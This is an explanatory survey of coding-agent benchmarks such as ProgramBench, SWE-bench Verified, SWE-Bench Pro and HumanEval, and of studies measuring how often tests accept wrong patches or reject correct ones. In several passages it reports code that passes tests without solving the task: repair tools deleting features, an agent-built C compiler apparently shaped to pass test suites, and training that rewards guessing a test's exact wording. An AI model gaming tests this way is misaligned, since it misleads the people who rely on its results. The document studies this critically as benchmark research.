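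More often the information is available and the agent doesn't use it. Chen, Chang and colleagues give the example of gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. Its short introduction shows a few uses, but the program has a large library of functions in groups such as `math`, `net` and `crypto`. An agent running GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of groups on its fourth turn but never mentioned six of them again. It left those six out of its program, and that omission alone caused 126 tests to fail.

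When Chen, Chang and colleagues had a separate agent probe each program and write down its behaviour before coding began, pass rates rose by 6.9% to 21.3%, depending on the model. This suggests that many of the failed tests had been fair, because the agents could have found the answers by probing the programs more thoroughly.

### The first scores

ProgramBench appeared on 6 May 2026 with results for nine models, none of which fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most near misses, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. On average, it passed 51% of the tests. Within a week, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported the first complete solution. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two settings, once in C and once in Python. In July, Chen, Chang and colleagues still reported solve rates below 1% for the strongest models.

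MirrorCode's scores from June look very different. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and says no model solved any of the largest programs. Epoch AI's leaderboard has since dropped the small programs and changed the budgets, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper.

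So the same model scored 0% on one benchmark and 56% on the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the set-up. MirrorCode shows agents about two thirds of the tests, and Epoch AI allowed very long attempts, one of which ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. ProgramBench shows agents no tests and stops them after six hours. In 98% of runs, though, agents submitted their work before reaching any limit, perhaps because they did not know that anything was still wrong.

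The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the solve rate. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them with probability 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. The true odds are better because real failures cluster, with one missing feature failing many tests at once. Even so, programs that mostly work can score 0% solved, and readers need the share of tests passed to distinguish them from programs that don't.

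Scores on these benchmarks can also come from a different model than the one named. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% for Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench. A fallback occurs when Anthropic's safeguards pass a request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. All these figures date from the spring and summer of 2026 and are weak evidence about agents released since.

### Conformance suites and rival implementations

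A conformance suite tests whether software follows a public standard. Because the suite is meant to work for many implementations, its tests can't rely on the private details of any one. For example, a test for a C compiler is usually a small C program with a known result, and it doesn't matter how the compiler translates it.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an experiment that such suites made possible. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests of GCC, a long-established open-source compiler, and could build a working Linux kernel.

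Carlini could borrow existing test suites, but still spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The work included finding good suites, writing build scripts and checks for other open-source programs, and adding new tests after seeing what the agents got wrong. Carlini explained that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

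The kernel required another kind of oracle. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. The kernel was effectively a single test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a rival implementation. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files built by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both built by the agents' compiler, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

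The script checked only whether the resulting kernel worked, since two good compilers produce different machine code from the same file. This kind of comparison can still mislead, because two implementations may share a mistake or differ where the standard allows either result. C, for instance, doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so a test whose result depends on that order can't show which compiler is correct.

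The compiler also had weaknesses that its high pass rates didn't show. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code for Modular. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, writes that Lattner "knows more about C compilers than most". Lattner was generally impressed but found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond them. The agents had worked for two weeks against test suites that contained only the programs somebody had thought to include.

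### Checks written by hand

Many tasks have no ready-made oracle. Suppose the request is to set up a mailing list that members can post to and strangers can't. There is no merged fix or earlier program to draw on, and no standard specifies who the members are. Someone has to decide what state the machine should be in when the task is done and write code that checks for it, as in Terminal-Bench.

Good checks of this kind often have to use the machine as well as inspect it. For the mailing list, the grader can send one message from a member and one from a stranger, then see which arrives. Reading the configuration file would be easier, but the file can look correct even if the mail server never loaded it. Some results appear only later. To check a nightly backup, the grader has to trigger the job or move the clock forward.

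People have to write a new check for every task, since a check for a mailing list can't test a backup. This work is the human oracle cost that Barr and colleagues described, and it is one reason Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench.

Authors can also save work by taking part of the expected answer from existing software. In Bercovich's Windows XP task, the file fingerprints and the reference screenshot came from a working copy of Windows.

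## How often do tests accept wrong code?

Published estimates of how many passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong range from about 1% to 20%. The studies added tests to the benchmark and counted the patches that no longer passed. They differ mainly in how hard they searched for errors and what they counted as an error.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers ran into this problem years before language models could fix bugs. An automated program repair tool makes many small changes to a faulty program and keeps a version that passes the test suite. One prominent tool, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They distinguished plausible patches, which give the right output for every input in the test suite, from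 correct patches, which remove the bug. GenProg had found a correct patch for 2 of the 105 bugs.

For 37 of the 55 bugs, the patches weren't plausible. Some tests had checked only that the program exited with code zero, not what it printed. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. If a test fails in a feature that no other test uses, deleting that feature is enough to pass. Some of these deletions opened security holes.

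Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3. Both counts were at least as high as those of GenProg and the two other tools they examined.

These repair tools could run the tests that decided their success. Smith and others found in 2015 that tests withheld from a repair tool help expose its wrong patches, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu's *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). SWE-bench withholds its fail-to-pass tests, so an agent can't keep changing its patch until they pass. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that findings about repair tools may not apply to SWE-bench. A wrong patch can still pass if the tests don't check the behavior it gets wrong.

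### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* describes EvalPlus, the method that lowered models' scores on HumanEval. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs. A program then produced up to a thousand more by making small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764. (The first figure is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7 because it includes random inputs that four of the problems use.)

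GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. With the original test inputs, the elements happened to come out in the right order.

The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger set.

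The added tests also exposed defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, which served as the oracle. One was meant to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error. The EvalPlus team rewrote all the reference solutions before relying on them. They also wrote preconditions for 83 problems to exclude test inputs the functions were not meant to handle.

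### Why covering a line doesn't mean checking its result

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring test quality objectively, for example by coverage. But coverage counts the lines a test runs, and a test can run a line without checking its result. One ProgramBench test, for example, only required `--help` to end without an error. Even a test that checks the result may use an input for which a correct program and a wrong one give the same result.

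Zhu and colleagues mention ReLU, a neural network function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves all others unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass, even though the tests run every line and check every output. In KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write small programs for graphics processors, tests whose inputs varied too little overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points.

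Mutation testing measures how well tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing "<" to "<=". These copies are called mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, and a surviving mutant may mean that a check is missing.

In the line counter example, deleting the condition that the file has text turns the correct patch A into patch C, which miscounts empty files. The two tests can run every line of patch C and still pass, so coverage doesn't reveal that a test is missing. Mutation testing would reveal it, because patch C would survive as a mutant.

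A drawback of this method is that some mutants behave exactly like the original program. No fair test can reject them, so someone has to separate them from the faulty ones.

The EvalPlus team compared these measures while looking for a smaller set of tests that would work almost as well as all 764. They kept the original tests and added just enough new ones to match the full set's branch coverage (the share of the program's alternative paths that the tests take), catch the same mutants, or catch the same wrong programs written by other language models.

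| Tests used | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen for killing mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen for killing other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests | 764 | 76.2% |

GPT-4's score fell by 12.2 points on the full set of tests. The tests chosen for coverage took the same branches as the full set but accounted for only 2.4 of those points. Those chosen for killing mutants accounted for 5.5, and those chosen with real wrong programs for 9.7. With weaker models, choosing tests by mutants was little better than choosing them by coverage, but using real wrong programs worked best for every model. Language models seem to make similar mistakes, so one model's errors are a good guide to what the tests for another should check.

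### Looking for wrong patches in SWE-bench

EvalPlus can't be applied directly to SWE-bench, because a patch there may change several files of a large project and has no single list of inputs to vary. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the request, the existing tests and the project's structure, decide where new tests belonged, and write them. They ran these tests on the reference solution and on patches that agents had submitted to the leaderboards by December 2024. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak.

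In one task, a user wanted the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data when fitting a curve to x and y values. The original test had missing values in both x and y. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error on an added test, which had a missing value only in x.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these 26 tasks, and 92 of those patches (15.7%) failed the tests that UTBoost added. The study's total of 169 wrong patches also includes ones that had passed because the harness misread its test logs.

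SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers' fix changed. Wang and colleagues first ran the remaining test files on 877 passing patches from three agents that scored between 53% and 62% on SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that existing tests miss. It traces which functions lead from the existing tests to the changed code, then gives a language model both the agent's patch and the reference solution and asks it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each generated test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable tests.

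One such test, from PatchDiff, tried to create a SymPy point with imaginary coordinates. A user had complained that creating an ordinary point with evaluation switched off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The developers corrected the faulty check, but an agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error for ordinary points but also let users create points with imaginary coordinates.

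PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the request didn't say which behaviour the user wanted. In one, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure to a file. The agent's patch and the developers' fix both solved this, but only the developers' fix kept the figure's link to the drawing surface after reloading. Nobody had said whether the figure should keep that link.

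Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, counting only the clear errors and those that the projects' own tests had caught. If so, the three agents' scores were about 6 percentage points too high.

### SWE-ABS

Boxi Yu, first author of *UTBoost*, took a more aggressive approach in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

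In the first stage, the model reads the request, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes new tests with as many unusual cases as it can think of. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any that require details specific to the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program works out which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't cover all of these lines, the model writes more.

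The second stage uses a form of mutation testing in which a language model writes the faulty code, replacing mechanical changes like "<" to "≤". The model has to write a patch that is wrong, relates to the request and still passes the original tests. Three models then vote on whether the patch behaves differently from the reference solution. If it does and it passes the new tests, the model writes a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. If the patch is equivalent to the reference solution but fails a test, the model loosens that test.

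One deliberately wrong patch was for the astronomy library Astropy. A user wanted Astropy to ignore case when reading a certain type of data file, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the original tests used only the first two spellings.

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on all 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. At least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

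All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within nine points of each other. A separate comparison covered 29 models that could use only a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8% to 74%, and no model moved more than three places. False accepts therefore matter most when ranking agents with similar scores.

Most of the effect came from the model's first attempt at writing tests, which exposed a wrong patch in 190 tasks. The coverage step raised the count to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. As in the EvalPlus results, running more of the code helped a little, and aiming tests at particular mistakes helped much more.

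The main example in *SWE-ABS* is django-10973, a task to make Django pass the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Python accepts only text as the value of an environment variable. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches left it unchanged. The original tests used only text passwords, so all 25 patches passed. They fail the added test, which uses the number 123456 as the password.

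The original tests ran the line that sets the password and checked its result, but missed the problem because they never tried another type of input. It is less clear that the 25 patches are wrong. The request doesn't mention numeric passwords, and someone could reasonably argue that a password should be text. These patches might well have counted as undecidable by Wang and colleagues' standards.

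Other patches are more clearly wrong. One task was to make Sphinx, a documentation generator, print Python expressions such as `A[1, 2]` without extra brackets. An agent's patch removed the brackets everywhere, which turned `A[()]` into `A[]`. That isn't valid Python, so the patch is incorrect under any interpretation of the request.

### Are the added tests too strict?

Added tests may also reject correct patches, especially when the model writing them can see the reference solution. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the reference solution. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displayed certain values. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and an added test required this limit, though nobody had requested it.

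Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the final figures. When they excluded the tasks altogether, 1,683 patches were still rejected, or 15.2% of the total, so the result doesn't depend on the tasks where they found a problem. It is unknown how many overly strict tests they missed.

The paper's other checks provide little evidence about whether tests reject correct patches that take a different approach. The second stage loosens tests that reject correct alternatives, but it only gets such alternatives by accident, when the model is supposed to write a wrong patch and writes a correct one. The example in the paper differs from the reference solution only by a missing comment, and a test that accepts such a near copy can still reject a correct patch that solves the problem in another way.

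Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). But they had no category for patches that were correct or couldn't be judged. Wang and colleagues, who allowed for such patches, couldn't reach a verdict on two thirds of their sample.

Even a loosened test can be too narrow. In another Astropy task, users had complained about a confusing error message. The model's first test required an exact message, while the revised one requires only certain phrases, including "expected", "found" and "first column". A patch that explained the problem more clearly without using those phrases would fail.

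A better check would be to collect correct patches that people or agents wrote independently and count how many the new tests reject. Without that check, 19.78% is best read as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter set of tests. Many of these patches are certainly wrong, but probably not all.

### Why the estimates differ

| Tests | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
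| UTBoost's added tests, run again for *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 105 (1.0%) |
| All of the projects' own tests | 877 from 3 agents | 68 (7.8%) |
| The projects' own tests, PatchDiff and manual inspection | 877 from 3 agents | 11.0% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The table omits UTBoost's figure of 15.7% because that figure covers only patches for the 26 tasks where the method had found weak tests. The share across all tasks is much smaller. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the newer patches, about 1% failed.

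The rejection rate depends partly on the agent. The SWE-ABS tests rejected about 15% of the passing patches from OpenHands with GPT-5, but 29% of those from Claude 4 Sonnet with only a command line. The choice of agents can't explain the gap between UTBoost and SWE-ABS, though, because the table compares both on the same 11,041 patches.

That gap comes from how the studies searched for errors. UTBoost's model wrote tests from the request and the existing tests, without seeing the developers' fix. SWE-ABS used a newer model, showed it the reference solution and gave it specific wrong patches to catch. PatchDiff also benefited from having a target. Wang and colleagues were able to compare it with two general-purpose test generators on 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of them and the other tools found none, partly because those tools often failed to produce any tests.

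The studies also treat unclear cases differently. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it clearly broke something or failed to do what the user had asked, while Yu and colleagues counted every patch that failed their corrected tests. If all 51 undecidable patches in Wang and colleagues' sample were wrong, the same calculation would give an error rate of about 31% instead of 11%. Better tests can't narrow that range, because the requests don't specify which behaviour is right.

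## How often do tests reject correct code?

By different estimates, about 5% to 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that can reject a correct fix. The share is above half in unscreened collections and among the tasks that strong agents keep failing. Most studies count tasks rather than rejected patches because it is hard to establish that a rejected patch was correct.

### Requirements missing from the request

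Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which say what type a value should have. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out, the request never mentions this function, so other correct fixes fail with an import error, as patch D did in the line counter example. This task, pylint-4551, is in the benchmark even though Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such cases.

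Other tests require one particular result when several would be correct. In django-16667, Django's date selector crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, note that the user asked only for the crash to stop, while the test requires the exact return value "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the selector returns the submitted date. A fix that follows that convention stops the crash but fails the test.

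Tests can also cover work that the task description doesn't request. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a (mod p), and a user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed this together with two other issues in a single pull request. The task, sympy-18199, uses the tests for all three issues but describes only the reported bug. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

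Occasionally the test is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that audits 100 random tasks, describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had added an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly did the same as "is one of". They corrected it later, but the benchmark uses the original tests. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false, and an agent that writes the operator correctly fails.

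An overspecified test and an underspecified request are often the same problem, and changing either the test or the request could fix it. A test can still fairly require some details that the request leaves out. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a requirement as an error only if neither the request nor the codebase contains the information needed to meet it. Under this rule, a test may require code to follow the project's naming conventions, which an agent can learn by reading the codebase, but it may not require the exact wording of a new warning unless the request gives it.

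Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. About half of the flawed tasks had tests for behaviour the request didn't ask for. Tests also required unstated function names or arguments, exact strings, or arbitrary design choices, each in about a fifth of the flawed tasks. Some tasks had several of these problems.

Such details matter because correct patches often differ from the developers' own. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' fixes. Some of these changed a different part of the program.

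### OpenAI's audits

When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI reported that 61.1% of these tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% had underspecified requests. Three annotators rated each task, and a severe rating from any one was enough to exclude it, so these figures are high by design. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks.

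It still missed many problems. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked functionality the request didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

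The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The audit sampled tasks that a model often failed, and tests that reject correct fixes are unusually common in such a sample because they cause failures. Wu and colleagues decline to pool error rates from different studies because each rate depends on how the researchers chose their sample. The audit does suggest a minimum of about 16% for the whole benchmark, since it found about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, and there may be more among the 362 that the engineers didn't review.

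Brand and Denain reached a lower figure in June 2025. They examined 40 of the tasks that none of the top five agents on the leaderboard could solve, judged 14 of them (35%) invalid, and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. They deliberately judged the tasks harshly. For example, they counted one task as flawed because the request mentioned a problem with negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes, although a careful developer might well handle both. Their lower figure is odd, since they judged harshly and stil examined a harder set of tasks than OpenAI did. OpenAI's larger teams may have found problems that Brand and Denain missed, or may have been quicker to call a requirement unfair.

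In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. In July, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

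Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages describe the whole benchmark, although nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed. They also include tasks whose tests are too weak. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the pipeline.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of those. Weak tests explain some of these passes. A model may also happen to make the same choice as the developers, or have memorized it during training. OpenAI found evidence of such memorization on SWE-bench Verified.

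In a smaller audit, the company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the results. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Choosing tasks at random helps make them representative, but 30 is a small sample, the judge can make mistakes, and Datacurve has an interest in the result because it offers a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

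### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overspecified tests with language models. They prompted the models to imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the request, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. Assuming each developer writes a correct fix, the models rate on a scale from 1 to 4 whether all the fixes would pass the fail-to-pass tests.

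| Score | What the tests check | Would every reasonable correct fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour described in the request, or its own example | Yes |
| 2 | Also things a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message | No |
| 4 | How the developers wrote the fix, such as a private function or an unstated new name | No |

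Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored every task based on the request and the tests, without access to the codebase or the reference solution. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as overspecified only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

They checked this method on 112 tasks that human reviewers had found overspecified, and it flagged 89% of them. It also flagged 4% of 94 tasks that appeared to be fine. All three of OpenAI's annotators had approved these 94 tasks, and at least 90% of the top agents had solved them, with patches that differed from one another. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of them, so requiring the models to agree helped a lot.

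The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). Model fees for all the scoring came to $94. Adjusting the 23% for the two measured error rates barely changes it, but both rates come from clear cases, and the models' accuracy on borderline cases is unknown. The false-flag rate on SWE-Bench Pro is also unknown, because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks that they could assume were fine.

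The models also had no access to the project's conventions, which might settle a detail that the request leaves open. A flag means only that at least one reasonable fix would fail, and such fixes may be rare. Nearly all the top agents passed the four tasks that the method flagged by mistake. The tests for these tasks required specific choices, such as a certain order for a list, but agents usually made those choices anyway.

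### Flawed tests among the hardest tasks

The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Two other studies also found that agents solved flawed tasks less often. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared the request with the developers' pull request for every task in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch in 13.6%. These mismatches include problems other than overspecified tests, such as pull requests that introduced new bugs. The table shows the share of flawed tasks in each study, grouping tasks by how often agents solved them.

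| Study | Flawed, among tasks never solved | Flawed, among tasks solved more often |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and He | 41.2% (by any of 131 agents) | 5.7% (by more than 100 agents) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 85% (by any of 30 agents) | 5% (by at least 90% of agents) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 74% (in 8 attempts by one small model) | 20% (in 1 to 7 of the 8 attempts) |

The gap remained, at 62% against 12%, when Zhang and colleagues compared only tasks with one fail-to-pass test. They made this comparison because hard tasks might have more complicated tests, with more opportunities for an unfair requirement. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many of the hard tasks are unsolved because their tests reject correct fixes. As agents improve, they solve the tasks that are merely difficult, so flawed tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

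Flawed tasks also affect training. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, because the model can't learn from a task with no successes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, doing so removed 40% of the flawed tasks from a training set, but the remaining flawed tasks still supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model could learn.

One of these tasks asked for a deprecation warning in the data library pandas without specifying its text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced the developers' sentence. Four others failed only the test for that sentence. Training on these grades rewards a model for guessing or remembering the developers' wording. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on most of SWE-bench Verified than models trained on the original tasks, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench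 Pro.

### Why false rejects are harder to prove

A false reject is harder to prove than a false accept, which takes only one input that the patch handles wrongly, such as the empty file for patch C. To prove a false reject, someone has to show that the rejected patch is correct, and as Dijkstra observed, testing can't show the absence of bugs. They also have to decide that the requirement the patch failed was never part of the request.

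Zhang and colleagues used patches that each tested a single requirement. When a model suspected that a requirement was unfair, AI agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the request but differed from the reference solution on that point, then ran the tests on it. The task counted as flawed if the tests rejected the alternative and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the request. When the Claude and GPT models disagreed or were unsure about a task, they reviewed each other's patches and debated the verdict. By this method, 1,091 of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, close to the 61.1% that OpenAI's annotators had flagged in the unscreened SWE-bench.

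Running the tests proves that they depend on the disputed detail. Whether an agent should have known that detail is a matter of judgment, which was mostly left to language models here. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious requirements without knowing the models' verdicts, and agreed that the request and the codebase left 33 of them open. Of 30 requirements that the models had cleared, one researcher considered three open and the other considered one open. The models' verdicts were therefore informative, but they probably faulted the tests somewhat too often.

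### What passing a loosened test proves

Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, for example by checking for the right type of error instead of an exact message. They then collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 agents. Each patch had failed its task's fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

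In one task, Django's login form had stopped limiting the length of usernames in the browser. The original test required the form to store the limit as the number 255. An agent's patch stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. A loosened version of the test checks the page instead, and 22 of the 23 patches that failed the original test passed it.

In that case, it is fairly clear that the original test was unfair. In general, though, passing a loosened test shows only that the loosened requirement caused the original failure. The patch is correct only if the request didn't include that requirement and the patch has no other faults. Loosened tests are no better at finding other faults than the originals, which already accept some wrong patches.

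Aggarwal and Hu required the loosened tests to reject the unfixed code and to accept the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. These checks can't detect a test that has become too loose. In pylint-4661, a user wanted Pylint to stop storing data directly in the home directory and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The original test required a cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 agents passed it. The loosened test accepts almost any full path that contains the name "pylint". All 30 agents' patches passed it, but so would a patch that put the data in `/tmp/pylint`, a directory for temporary files.

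To see how many patches pass just because a test is weaker, Aggarwal and Hu ran the experiment on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that the tests were fine but to loosen one requirement anyway. This time, 29% of the 417 patches that had failed before now passed. Most of these came from five tasks. For four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Claude had removed a fair requirement, so the tests accepted wrong code.

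The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests are too strict. When Claude was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it did not loosen them for any of the 79 unflagged tasks. That result is less convincing than it looks, because the same model had helped choose which tasks to flag.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the top 30 agents would have solved 33 to 60 more tasks, raising its score by 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound because they inspected only a few of the patches.

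Stricter tests can reject correct code, and looser tests can accept wrong code. Yu and colleagues caught more wrong patches by adding tests, but the first versions of those tests were too strict in 53 tasks. Adding the missing detail to the request avoids this trade-off because the tests stay the same. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks this way, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in SWE-Gym. On 154 repaired tasks, a small model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of 8 attempts. In one case, one added sentence raised the count from zero to seven. On 92 unchanged tasks that they measured again, the average stayed the same.

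This is better evidence of unfair tests than passes on loosened tests, since the new patches met every original requirement. But an added sentence may also make a task easier by hinting at the solution, although Zhang and colleagues had two models check for such hints. They kept only 184 of 588 attempted repairs, so the average may not apply to the tasks they couldn't repair.

### Why METR found so few false rejects

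METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) seems to contradict these results. METR asked maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers judged a patch valid for only one of them (3.7%). METR took this as support for treating failed patches as real failures in its main analysis.

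However, the maintainers applied a stricter standard by judging whether they would merge a patch, which depends on code quality as well as behaviour. They accepted only 68% of the human-written reference patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. A patch that fixed the bug with clumsy code could therefore count as a failure in METR's study and as a false reject in the others.

The sample was also small, and it was not random because the patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

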